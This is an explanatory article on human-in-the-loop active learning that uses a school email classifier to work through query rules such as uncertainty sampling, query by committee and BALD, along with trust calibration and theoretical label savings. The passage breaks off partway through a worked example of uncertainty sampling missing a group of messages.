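# Human-in-the-loop active learning: how the learner chooses its questions, how people's corrections change them, and whether the two cooperate

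## What happens in one round of learning with a person in the loop?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the model chooses which examples a person should label. Ordinary training begins with a large set of examples that people have already labelled. Labelling is expensive when it takes an expert's time, while unlabelled messages, scans or photographs often cost almost nothing to collect. An active learner therefore starts with a few labels and requests more for the examples whose labels should improve it most. In human-in-the-loop versions, the person may also see what the model predicts, and sometimes why, and correct either one. Each correction can change which example the model asks about next.

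### One round, with a school mailbox

A school office that receives several thousand emails a term might want a program to move complaints into their own folder. The secretary first labels ten messages by hand as "complaint" or "other". These ten are the labelled set, and the thousands of unlabelled messages are the pool. The secretary is the annotator, the person who answers the program's questions. The budget is 200 answers, which is as much of the secretary's time as the office can spare.

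The program uses the ten labels to fit a classifier, a model that assigns each example to one of a fixed set of classes. A very simple classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights in a message. Suppose "refund" gets +2, "broken" +1, "thanks" −2 and every other word 0, and a total above zero means "complaint". Totals of exactly zero mark the decision boundary, the line between the two classes. The message "Thanks for the refund" falls on this boundary because +2 and −2 cancel, so the classifier has no basis for choosing either class.

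Under uncertainty sampling, the most common way of picking questions, the program selects the example for which the model's prediction is least certain. So it takes this message from the pool and shows it to the secretary as the query. The secretary answers "other". The program moves the message into the labelled set, deducts one answer from the budget and fits the classifier again, now to eleven labels.

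After refitting, "thanks" might weigh −3 and "refund" +1.5. Another message in the pool, "Thanks, but the projector is still broken and I want a refund," used to score +1, which correctly marked it as a complaint. It now scores −0.5, so one honest answer has introduced an error for the moment. The message is also closer to the boundary than before, so the learner is now likely to ask about it next.

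In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) describe the same cycle, which runs for at most T rounds and stops early if the model is good enough. The aim is to get the best model with the fewest questions, or at the lowest total cost if some questions cost more than others.

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) lists three assumptions behind this simplified version: that a single annotator is always available and always right, that every answer costs the same, and that questions only ask for a class label. In its example, experts rate how much solar generation a local electricity grid can take. The experts may disagree, lack time or be unwilling to judge a hard case, and one may charge more than another.

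### What the person can answer

Herde and colleagues use "annotation" for any reply to a query, including "I have no idea!", so class labels are one special case. A query can also be about something other than an example's class, such as whether two examples belong to the same class.

The simplest useful answer is a label. When the secretary types "complaint", the program gets a new training example but no information about why the message is a complaint.

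The program can instead show its guess and ask for a yes or a no. With two folders, a "no" is enough to determine the label, but with ten it rules out only one. *Q&A Label Learning* (2023) generalizes this by having the program propose a set of classes and ask whether the item belongs to any of them. A "yes" narrows the label to that set, and a "no" rules out every class in it.

Some outputs are too large to label in one go. If the program ranks the day's messages by urgency, the secretary is unlikely to write out the perfect order, but can easily drag one message from ninth place to second. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, built a theory around answers of this kind, in which the user returns an output that is better than the model's and need not be the best possible. They grade an answer by how much of the available improvement it captures.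 If U measures how useful an output is to the user, y is the model's output, ȳ the user's version and y* the best one, then the answer is informative to degree α, a number above 0 and at most 1, when

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α · (U(y*) − U(y)).

People give such answers without noticing. Shivaswamy and Joachims took records of 16 students who had used Google to answer ten questions, and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. The clicks were a noisy signal, but the new order was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to human assessors' relevance ratings. In most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the order stayed the same.

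The last kind of answer, an explanation correction, concerns the model's reasons. Suppose the canteen closes on Mondays, and every complaint in the labelled set mentions Monday. The classifier may then give "Monday" a high weight. When a new complaint comes in, the program files it correctly and highlights the words that counted most, "refund" and "Monday". Giving the correct label wouldn't help, because the program already has it right, but the secretary can strike out "Monday" as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting ask for an explanation correction whenever the prediction is right but the reasons are wrong. When the prediction is wrong, they ask only for the correct label. Their algorithm, CAIPI, runs the whole loop of questions, explanations and corrections, and includes a separate step that turns a struck-out word into extra training examples.

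There is some evidence that people would want to give answers like this. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Simone Stumpf and colleagues, who showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited them to correct its mistakes in any way they liked. The participants gave roughly 500 pieces of feedback of widely varying types. A learning algorithm, however, can use only the feedback that its designers have found a way to feed in.

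### Who chooses the examples

Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, distinguish active learning from two related approaches by who controls the learning. The system controls it in active learning, while in machine teaching a human expert does, by choosing what to show the model. Interactive machine learning lies between them, with a closer exchange between person and system. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes people in active learning more bluntly, as data-labelling oracles.

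*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to show how much the choice of examples can matter. Every example is a number between 0 and 1. Numbers below some unknown threshold are negative, the rest are positive, and the learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the examples arrive at random, the gap around the threshold shrinks roughly as 1/n after n examples, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels. An active learner can ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval and discard half of it after every answer, so ten questions are enough to cut the interval to 1/1,024 of its original length. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, whatever the required precision.

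The figure of two is optimistic for human teachers because it assumes the teacher knows exactly where the boundary is. The secretary recognises a complaint on sight but could not state the boundary as a list of word weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a human teacher may fall short of the optimum.

In interactive machine learning, pace matters as much as control. Amershi and colleagues define it by updates that are rapid (the model changes at once), focused (it changes in one respect) and incremental (the change is small), so that people can see what their input did. They contrast this with a project in which specialists grouped protein structures by computer, met the biochemists to hear what was wrong with the groups, adjusted the settings and then called another meeting. Crayons, a system that Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen presented in 2003, was faster. Users brushed strokes over a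 picture to mark foreground and background, and the program promptly redrew its division of the whole image. Most users said they concentrated on the parts it had got wrong. They did not need to be asked about those parts because they could see the errors on the screen.

Real systems mix these arrangements. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews tools in which people correct a program's outlines of objects in images. The program may pick the view while the person picks the spot to mark. Sporring finds it more informative to say who makes each choice than to give the whole system one name. The same applies to a mailbox in which the program picks the message and the secretary picks the word to strike out.

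### Trust, reliance and calibration

At some point the office has to decide whether to let the program file messages unchecked. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the complaints folder to the program. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on.

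People can also rely on a system they don't trust. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI systems unreliable, especially at mathematics, but still relied on them. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Neither a questionnaire about trust nor a usage log would alone have shown both the students' doubts and their reliance.

People can trust a machine too much or too little, so designers should not always aim for more trust. Lee and See give examples of both problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between trust and the machine's real ability. Calibrated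 trust rises and falls with how good the system is. Ideally, it also distinguishes between the system's functions, so that the secretary might leave refund requests to the program but still read anything sarcastic.

A parallel standard applies to behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well and still be unable to tell good advice from bad.

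A little practice does not seem to be enough to calibrate people's trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK each judge 15 outputs of a program that classifies skin lesions, shown alongside the program's explanations. Over the 15 cases, their trust came no closer to matching the program's actual performance. Fifteen cases is few, and the participants never learned the true diagnoses, whereas an annotator who knows the right answers could check the outputs against them. The result is still evidence against assuming that exposure alone calibrates trust.

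Calibration also works only where somebody can say which outputs were correct, as Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They give the example of a hiker in a storm whose program correctly names the shorter path, which turns out to have no shelter. There is no clear answer to whether the hiker was right to trust the program. Sorting complaints mostly avoids this problem, since the secretary can open the folder and count the mistakes.

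### The claim that the loop is cooperative

Teso and Kersting object that ordinary active learning shows the person too little. The secretary labels message after message without seeing what the program predicts or whether the last answer made any difference. They think adding the program's prediction to each query is not enough, because active learning deliberately selects informative queries, on which the model is uncertain and probably wrong, so the person would see only the model's worst predictions.

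They propose explanatory interactive learning, in which each query comes with a prediction and the reasons for it, and the person can correct both. They conclude that this turns active learning into "a cooperative learning process between the machine and the user", because each side has an ability the other lacks. The person cannot optimise predictions globally. A secretary, for example, could not tune thousands of word weights to minimise errors across a whole mailbox. The machine can do that, but it cannot resolve ambiguities in the data. If every labelled complaint contains both "refund" and "Monday", the labels fit either word equally well, so the machine needs the secretary to tell it which one matters.

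This is a persuasive account of why correcting explanations should help, but a weaker argument that the person and the machine cooperate. A loop that collects only labels already divides the work in much the same way, with the person supplying knowledge and the machine doing the fitting. A shared goal is also a weak standard for cooperation. Shivaswamy and Joachims include one in their definition of coactive learning, and by that standard anyone who clicks on a search result is cooperating with the search engine.

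Teso and Kersting also studied trust and the effect of corrections separately, so no person both saw the explanations and corrected them. The 17 students whose trust they measured looked at learning sessions in which someone else supplied the labels and nobody corrected an explanation. The corrections that improved the model came from a simulated annotator, a program that answers from stored labels, and were always right.

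The claim needs a standard that a learner could fail. On the working definition used from here on, a learner is cooperative if it passes four tests:

- It asks what people can answer. A program that keeps sending the secretary garbled fragments, because those happen to lie nearest the boundary, fails.
- It changes as their corrections intend. If the secretary strikes out "Monday" and the classifier shifts its weight to "canteen", the correction has had an effect, but the wrong one.
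- It reads their choices as informative. A secretary who picks one message out of thousands to show what a complaint looks like has conveyed more than its label, and a standard learner uses only the label.
- It leaves them with an accurate view of its ability. After 200 answers the secretary should have a fair idea of how often the program errs, and on what sort of message.

These tests, which Teso and Kersting did not propose, are meant to make their claim checkable. A learner can pass one and fail another. For example, corrections might steadily improve the classifier while the secretary concludes from the run of hard questions that it is hopeless.

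## How does the learner decide which example to ask about?

The program in the school office scores every message in the pool and asks the secretary about the one with the highest score. The query rule is the formula for this score. The simplest rules use only the current model's probabilities. Others compare several models that fit the existing labels about equally well, or estimate how much an answer would improve later predictions.

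### Three ways to score uncertainty

Lewis and Gale (1994) coined the term "uncertainty sampling" in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They trained a separate classifier for each of ten subjects, such as "budget" or "hostages", on the titles of Associated Press news stories. In each round, the classifier estimated the probability that each unlabelled title belonged to its subject, and a simulated annotator labelled titles with probabilities close to 0.5. In the best case, this cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 500.

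Lewis and Gale compared it with relevance sampling, which asks about the titles most likely to belong to the subject. Relevance sampling suits a reader who is searching for relevant stories. But they warned that it becomes less effective for training a classifier as the classifier improves, and that it tends to pick redundant examples.

With three or more classes, there are several ways to say what "least sure" means. If p₁ is the probability of the most likely class and p₂ that of the runner-up, the usual scores are:

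- Least confidence: 1 − p₁. The program asks about the example with the highest value.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂. The program asks about the example with the lowest value.
- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all the classes. The program asks about the example with the highest value. Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely.

These scores can rank the same messages differently. Suppose the office now wants three folders, for complaints, enquiries and absence notes. One message reads, "Can anyone tell me why the coach was late again?" The model gives it probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Another contains only the subject line "Re: Tuesday" and gets 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

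| Score | Coach message | "Re: Tuesday" | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | "Re: Tuesday" |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.10 | Coach message |
| Entropy | 1.23 bits | 1.57 bits | "Re: Tuesday" |

The margin depends only on the two leading classes, so it favours the near-tie between complaint and enquiry. Entropy depends on all three classes, so it favours "Re: Tuesday", which is close to the maximum of about 1.58 bits. Least confidence agrees with entropy here, but the two can differ. If one message is at (0.50, 0.50, 0) and another is at (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), least confidence picks the first because its top probability is lower, while entropy picks the second because it has 1.44 bits and the first has 1.

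Which score is better depends partly on what the office wants. If it only cares how many messages land in the wrong folder, the margin is a natural choice, because it picks out messages that a small change in the model would move to another folder. If the office plans to use the probabilities themselves, say to decide which messages to check by hand, entropy fits better. Experiments comparing the scores have had mixed results. None of the three scores accounts for the possibility that the secretary has no more idea than the model where a message belongs, as may be the case with "Re: Tuesday".

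With two classes, the three scores agree. If the larger probability is p, the other is 1 − p. Least confidence is then 1 − p, the margin is 2p − 1, and entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which falls steadily from 1 bit at p = 0.5 to 0 at p = 1. All three therefore rank messages by how close p is to 0.5, as Lewis and Gale did.

The ranking depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Lewis and Gale's classifier treated the words in a title as independent evidence, which they never are, and probabilities calculated this way are systematically inaccurate. So Lewis and Gale added a correction with two adjustable numbers, fitted to the labelled titles. A correction like this can change which questions the program asks, because it moves the point at which the model gives a probability of 0.5.

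They thought the hardest requirement might be getting usable estimates of certainty from a classifier trained on very few examples. They also noted that a single classifier tends to underestimate the true uncertainty. After ten emails, the mailbox program may label a message with high certainty merely because one of its words appeared in two earlier complaints. If the label is wrong, uncertainty sampling is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because it asks about the messages whose labels are least certain.

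### Asking near the boundary

The simple mailbox classifier produces totals of word weights, not probabilities. The usual query rule for such a classifier is closest-to-margin, which asks about the example nearest the decision boundary. Let x list how often each word occurs in a message, w list the weights, and b be a constant added to every total. The distance from the message to the boundary is

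|w·x + b| / ||w||

where w·x is the sum of the weights multiplied by the word counts, and ||w|| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

In the mailbox example, the weights for "refund", "broken" and "thanks" began at +2, +1 and −2, and b was 0, so ||w|| = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The message about the broken projector had a total of +1, so its distance from the boundary was 1/3. The secretary's first answer changed the weights to +1.5, +1 and −3, which raised ||w|| to 3.5. The message's total is now −0.5, so its distance is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14, less than half what it was.

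Here, "margin" means the gap between a classifier's boundary and the nearest labelled examples on either side, not the gap between two probabilities. This meaning comes from support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place the boundary to make that gap as wide as possible.

If the program converted totals into probabilities with the standard logistic curve, a total of 0 would become 0.5, and closest-to-margin would pick the same message as uncertainty sampling. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification* (Tong and Koller, 2001) justified closest-to-margin without probabilities. Its argument concerns the version space, the set of all classifiers of the chosen type that agree with every label so far. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning for Image Retrieval* (Tong and Chang, 2001) set out the argument step by step for a program that learns which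 pictures a user is looking for.

Imagine a classifier with only two word weights and no constant. Doubling both weights never changes whether a total is above or below zero, so only the direction of w matters, and each classifier is like a compass bearing. Suppose the labels so far have ruled out all but an 80° range of bearings. Any new message divides that range into two parts, one where the classifiers call it a complaint and one where they don't. The secretary's answer eliminates one part.

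If every bearing in the range is equally likely to be the right one, a message that divides the range into 10° and 70° will leave 70° seven times out of eight and 10° otherwise, an average of 62.5°. A message that divides it into 38° and 42° leaves about 40° whatever the secretary says. Tong and Koller proved that halving the version space every time is the best strategy in a worst-case sense, meaning that after any given number of questions, no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected version space.

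With thousands of word weights, the program can't measure how every message would divide the version space, but it can use the SVM to estimate this. The SVM's weight vector is the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the version space, which is often roughly the middle of the space. Each message in the pool corresponds to a plane that divides the space, and the plane for the message closest to the SVM's boundary passes closest to that centre. Asking about that message should therefore eliminate roughly half of the remaining classifiers.

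This argument assumes that some classifier gets every label right. If the secretary mislabels one message, the answer eliminates the correct classifier, and the learner uses every later question to search a region that no longer contains it. After a few such mistakes, the version space may be empty. Tong and Chang reply that data with very many features are often separable, and that a small change to the kernel, the function that measures how similar two examples are, makes any data separable. This keeps the mathematics valid by letting the classifier fit the wrong label, but it doesn't reveal that the label is wrong.

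The sphere is also accurate only if all the examples, treated as vectors, have the same length. The vector of word counts for a three-page email is much longer than the one for a one-line note, so the office would have to rescale them. Tong and Chang avoided the problem by using a kernel that makes every length equal.

Even then, the rule isn't guaranteed to cut the version space even roughly in half. If the version space is long and thin, the largest sphere inside it may sit near one end, and a plane through the sphere's centre may cut off only a small piece. The pool may also contain no message whose plane passes near the middle. The rule can be unstable at first, so Tong and Chang's program showed users 20 random images in the first round and applied the rule only from the second.

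Shrinking the version space does not always reduce mistakes. Two classifiers might differ only in the weight they give to "marquee", a word that appears in three emails a year. Ruling one of them out shrinks the version space but barely changes which emails go into the complaints folder.

### Doubt that no label removes

Some uncertainty remains no matter which labels the learner gets, though the version-space argument assumes the right labels could eliminate all of it. Suppose parents often write "Great, another bake sale." Half of them mean it, half are complaining, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two. After a hundred labels, a good model will still correctly give the next such message a 0.5 probability of being a complaint.

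Now suppose the school receives its first message about mould. The model has no weight for the word, and it gives this message a probability of 0.5 too. Uncertainty sampling treats the two messages as equally good queries because their probabilities are the same, even though one label would teach the model a lot about mould and another label would teach it almost nothing about bake sales.

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) call the doubt about mould "model uncertainty" and the doubt about bake sales "observation uncertainty". Other researchers often call them epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a rule based on entropy alone can keep choosing the examples with the noisiest labels. In the school office, the secretary would use many of the 200 answers to guess which parents were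 being sarcastic.

### Query by committee

One way to separate the two kinds of doubt is to train several models and check where their predictions differ. Models trained on a hundred bake-sale messages should all give even odds for such messages, but their predictions for a message containing "mould" may differ if that word never appeared in their training data.

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee in 1992. In their version, the program takes unlabelled examples one at a time, draws two classifiers at random from the version space, and asks for a label only if the two disagree. Freund and colleagues later proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples examined, so the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. Lewis and Gale called this "a provocative result" but noted that it requires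 noise-free labels, a perfect classifier and a way to draw random members of the version space, all of which are problematic in real tasks. *Query by Committee Made Real* provides a method for drawing these random members, which also works with kernels.

Most committees are looser than this. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, long a standard reference on query rules, describes committees built by training models on different random samples of the labelled set, or by drawing several versions of a model according to how plausible each is. He found no agreement on the ideal size, though two or three members can be enough. The program then asks about the example with the most evenly split vote. If V(y) of the C members vote for class y, a common measure of the split is the vote entropy,

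−Σ (V(y)/C) log₂(V(y)/C)

A vote, however, ignores each member's confidence. Suppose the two members of a committee put the probability that the bake-sale message is a complaint at 0.55 and 0.45, and the probability for the mould message at 0.95 and 0.05. For both messages, the vote splits one to one and the average probability is 0.5, even though the members nearly agree about the bake sale and strongly disagree about the mould.

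### Information gain

Houlsby and colleagues' answer is a rule called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It starts with the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracts the uncertainty that the models have individually:

BALD(x) = H[average prediction for x] − average of H[each model's prediction for x]

H stands for entropy. The average prediction for both messages is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. For the bake sale message, each model's prediction has an entropy of about 0.99 bits, leaving a score of less than 0.01. For the mould message, each has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, leaving a score of 0.71. BALD therefore selects the mould message. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies the rule to classifying galaxies, describes the selection criterion as "confident disagreement between possible models".

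In the full version of the rule, the averages run over every possible setting of the model's parameters, weighted by how plausible the labels so far make each one. The score is then the amount of information, in bits, that the secretary's answer is expected to give about the parameters. Calculated directly, this is

H[θ | D] − average of H[θ | D, x, y] over the possible answers y

where θ stands for the parameters and D for the labels collected so far. The first term is the present uncertainty about the parameters, and the second is the uncertainty expected to remain after the answer. With 3,000 messages in the pool and two possible answers to each, the program would have to make 6,000 trial updates before every question.

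Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using the fact that a label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label. The program can therefore subtract entropies of predictions, as in the first formula, and needs to update its probability distribution over the parameters only once per round.

BALD is also closely related to query by committee. Settles describes measuring a committee's disagreement by how far each member's probabilities are, on average, from the committee's average, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. This quantity is exactly the BALD score for the same committee. Unlike a simple vote, BALD keeps the members' probabilities.

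Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on artificial and real datasets with stored labels. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy examples right on the decision boundary. Entropy alone and voting committees did poorly there, as expected from the theory. On another artificial dataset, which had no noise, entropy alone and BALD were equivalent. Across all the classification experiments, BALD needed fewer labels on average than the other methods to reach the same accuracy.

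On many of the real datasets, though, entropy alone did just as well. Houlsby and colleagues concluded that those datasets were mostly free of noise. Separating the two kinds of doubt therefore helps mainly when many examples are truly ambiguous. An office with clear rules about what counts as a complaint might gain little from it.

BALD also relies on the models' estimates of how noisy the labels are. Houlsby and colleagues found that it occasionally did badly on the first few questions, perhaps because the model overfitted the little data it had, and suggested choosing those examples at random. Averaging exactly over a neural network's parameters is infeasible, so researchers often switch off random parts of the network, record its prediction, repeat this several times and treat the results as a committee. How well BALD then works depends on whether the spread of those predictions reflects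 what the network has yet to learn.

None of these formulas accounts for the person answering. In *Galaxy Zoo*, an "informative" galaxy explicitly means one that is informative for the model. BALD may ask the secretary fewer impossible questions because it avoids ambiguous messages for which each model's prediction is uncertain. But it may still select a garbled message full of unfamiliar strings, because the models may make confident, conflicting predictions about it. The first test of a cooperative learner is whether it asks what people can answer, and BALD does better on this test than plain uncertainty sampling only as a side effect of how it measures uncertainty.

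### Odd examples

Garbled messages are also poor queries because few other messages resemble them. Settles reports a common concern that uncertainty sampling and query by committee are prone to picking outliers. An outlier can lie exactly on the decision boundary, but its label does little to help the learner classify the thousands of ordinary messages elsewhere.

Settles and Mark Craven's remedy, called information density, multiplies an example's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool:

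score(x) × (average similarity of x to the pool)^β

The number β controls how much similarity counts. Suppose a garbled message has an uncertainty score of 1.0 and an average similarity of 0.1, while an ordinary message about late coaches has 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 0, similarity has no effect and the program asks about the garbled message. With β = 1, the scores become 0.1 and 0.4, and it asks about the message on late coaches. The drawback is that the program takes longer to ask about rare kinds of complaint, which may also look unusual.

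*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes a related objection to BALD. Learning about a model's parameters is not the same as improving its predictions, and BALD ignores which inputs the model will have to handle. A label that settles the weight for "marquee" counts as information even if the word hardly ever appears again. The paper proposes scoring a question by how much information it should provide about predictions on the inputs the model will have to handle.

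A more direct approach is to estimate future errors. For every message in the pool and every label it might receive, the program refits the model, predicts the rest of the pool, and estimates how many of those predictions would be wrong. It then asks about the message whose label is expected to leave the fewest errors. Outliers cause less trouble here, because correcting the model on one strange message hardly changes the total. But the office would again need 6,000 refits per question, each followed by thousands of predictions. Settles thought this approach might require the most computation of all. In Houlsby and colleagues' experiments, a method of this type came closest to BALD, needing a median of 1.4 more labels, although it took much more computing time and had access to the test examples without their labels.

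### Asking several questions at once

The program described so far refits the model after every answer. That is impractical when refitting takes hours, as it can with a large neural network, or when the person would rather answer several questions together. Lewis and Gale's program requested four labels at a time. Tong and Chang's image search requested 20, because they expected users to lose patience with one image per round.

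The simplest way to choose a batch is to take the highest-scoring examples, but these may be almost identical. If ten parents forward the same letter about a cancelled trip, and the letter lies near the boundary, all ten copies rank at the top, even though labelling one would probably be enough to classify the other nine.

Lewis and Gale partly guarded against filling a batch with duplicates by taking half of it from titles just above a probability of 0.5 and half from those just below. Exact duplicates get the same probability, so they fall on the same side and normally make up at most half the batch. Copies with slightly different wording can still be chosen from both sides.

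*BatchBALD* (2019) addresses the same problem for information gain. Users of BALD had usually chosen the examples with the highest individual scores, which amounts to adding those scores together. This sum can overstate the information gained, as in the example of the two models that disagreed about mould. A second copy of the mould message would also score 0.71 bits, for a total of about 1.43. But if the only open question is which of two equally plausible models is right, there is just 1 bit to learn. BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole, by the information that all its labels together would give about the parameters. The two copies together score about 0.88 bits, so the second adds only about 0.17. A message on a different subject could add more, even if its individual score is lower.

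Other methods select examples spread across the whole pool, or combine spread with uncertainty. With any method, asking in batches delays the effect of the person's answers. In a batch of 20, the secretary's first answer cannot change any of the next 19 questions.

### Which rules people use now

Uncertainty sampling is still the usual starting point. IEEE's reference article *Active learning* calls it the default strategy and the baseline for every new method. *Uncertainty-based Query Sampling*, from the documentation for Dataiku's active learning library, presents least confidence and two related rules as the three strategies in common use. The documentation for small-text, another active learning library, cites both Settles's survey and the original BALD paper. Such documentation shows which rules are easy to find, but not how often people use them, so the case that BALD or query by committee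 is common in everyday projects is weaker.

Entropy can also be used in tasks other than sorting messages. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) trained programs to play simple games and to control blood glucose in a simulated patient. After each attempt, the program asked for feedback only on the actions with the highest entropy, meaning those it was least sure were the best available. Simulated trainers of varying reliability judged each of these actions right or wrong. In preliminary results, the programs learned faster this way in most of the tasks.

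A system that collects corrections can use any of these rules. In Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, selecting the query is a separate step that any active learner can perform. The school office could replace the margin score with BALD, and the secretary would still strike out "Monday" the same way.

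## When does asking about uncertain examples beat labelling at random?

Instead of using a query rule, the school office could draw 200 messages at random, ask the secretary to label them and fit the classifier once. This needs no computation between questions, so a query rule is worth using only if it gives a better classifier for the same number of answers. Suppose the secretary never makes a mistake, so that any difference between the two methods comes from the choice of messages.

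### From ten labels to almost no saving

Active learning does best on the threshold problem, where each answer can halve the interval that might contain the boundary between negatives and positives. Dasgupta applies this binary search to a pool of unlabelled points in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. After sorting 1,000 points, the learner needs only about ten answers to label them all, whereas ten random labels would typically leave around 180 undecided. In general, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels, but only about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

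A small change to the problem removes most of this advantage. Suppose the line is divided into 100 blocks of ten points, and only one block, which could be any of them, is positive. A negative answer rules out only the block it came from, so even the best possible query rule needs about 50 questions for an even chance of finding the positives, compared with about 67 for random labelling.

The problem is hard because the positives are rare. If they filled 300 of the 1,000 places, a few random questions would probably find one, and two binary searches would then locate both ends of the block with about 20 more questions. Dasgupta's bounds assume that there is no other information about where the rare class lies. He also shows that a few unusual points can provide such information, but the pool may have to be enormous to contain any.

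### What the theory guarantees

For classifiers with many features, the best-known guarantees concern learners that ask only about examples near their current boundary. *Margin Based Active Learning* (Balcan, Broder and Zhang, 2007) analysed a learner that repeatedly fits a boundary, requests labels within a band around it, and narrows the band. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) extended the guarantee to a broad family of data distributions, roughly those that form a single hump. With d features and a target error rate of ε, the number of labels needed grows approximately as d × log(1/ε), compared with d/ε for random labelling. Ignoring constants, a learner with 20 features needs about 2,000 more random labels to cut its error from 1% to 0.5%, but only about 20 more if it chooses which examples to label.

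The guarantee requires that some flat boundary through a known central point classify every example correctly, though Balcan and colleagues also cover one restricted form of noise. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) uses another of Dasgupta's examples to point out that no guarantee of this size can hold for all data.

Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, studied a randomised form of uncertainty sampling. Examples arrive one at a time, and the program requests a label with probability 1/(1 + μ|s|), where s is the classifier's score for the example and μ is a constant. With μ = 1, it always asks about an example that scores 0 and asks about one in four of those that score 3. If a linear classifier separates the classes with a margin, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples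 seen, including those the program never asked about. With noisy labels, the bound also has a term that remains as n grows and depends on the amount of noise. Labelling every example gives the same 1/n rate, so the number of labels saved depends on how many examples lie far from the boundary.

### Clean classes and enough labels

*On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) explains why the saving in labels varies so much between datasets. In logistic regression, which converts a weighted total into a probability p, the information that a label gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at the boundary, where p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 where p = 0.99, so a label at the boundary gives about 25 times as much information. When the classes overlap heavily, many random examples fall near the boundary anyway,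 but when they are well separated, most random labels go to examples that the model already classifies confidently and correctly.

This gives a rough formula for the saving. When the model's probabilities are accurate, the average of p(1 − p) over all examples lies between half the error rate and the full error rate. Dividing 0.25 by that average gives a saving factor between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error). At a final error rate of 5%, uncertainty sampling should need between a tenth and a fifth as many labels as random labelling. At 25%, it should need at least half as many.

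The derivation assumes a very large number of labels, but the pattern also appeared on 21 real datasets. Where the final error was below 10%, random labelling needed at least three times as many labels as asking about uncertain examples. Each run began with 100 randomly chosen labelled examples and continued to 1,000, and every dataset had fewer than 100 features.

Asking about examples near the decision boundary can work worse than labelling at random when there are fewer labels than features. In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) compared the two on 15 datasets from finance, chemistry and other fields, each with more than 100 features. They started with six labels and generally stopped when they had a quarter as many labels as features. On most of the datasets, random labelling was more likely to give the better classifier over a wide range of these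 label counts.

Suppose that only the word "refund" separates complaints from other messages, while hundreds of other words vary at random. Messages near the boundary hardly differ in their use of "refund", but they vary as much as any other messages in the irrelevant words. A classifier fitted to a few of them therefore gives those words too much weight. A better first model would not solve this. When Țifrea and colleagues selected examples by their distance from the true boundary, the results were even worse.

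The mailbox program has thousands of word weights and can ask for at most 200 answers, so in this respect it is closer to Țifrea and colleagues' datasets than to Mussmann and Liang's.

### A group the program never asks about

Uncertainty sampling can also fail with a single feature. Suppose the program only counts the negative words in a message and files it as a complaint if the count is above a threshold. The pool contains 1,000 messages:

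| Negative words | Messages | Kind | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | Routine notes | Other |
| 3 | 100 | Polite complaints | Complaint |
| 5 | 10 | Absence notes listing symptoms | Other |
| 9 | 450 | Angry complaints | Complaint |

The best threshold lies between 1 and 3. It misclassifies only the ten absence notes, for an error rate of 1%.

The secretary starts by labelling ten random messages. About 31% of the time, these include no polite complaints and no absence notes. The program then proceeds as follows:

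1. It puts the threshold at 5, halfway between the routine notes and the angry complaints.
2. It asks about an absence note, which lies exactly on the threshold. The secretary answers "other".
3. It moves the threshold to 7, halfway between 5 and 9.
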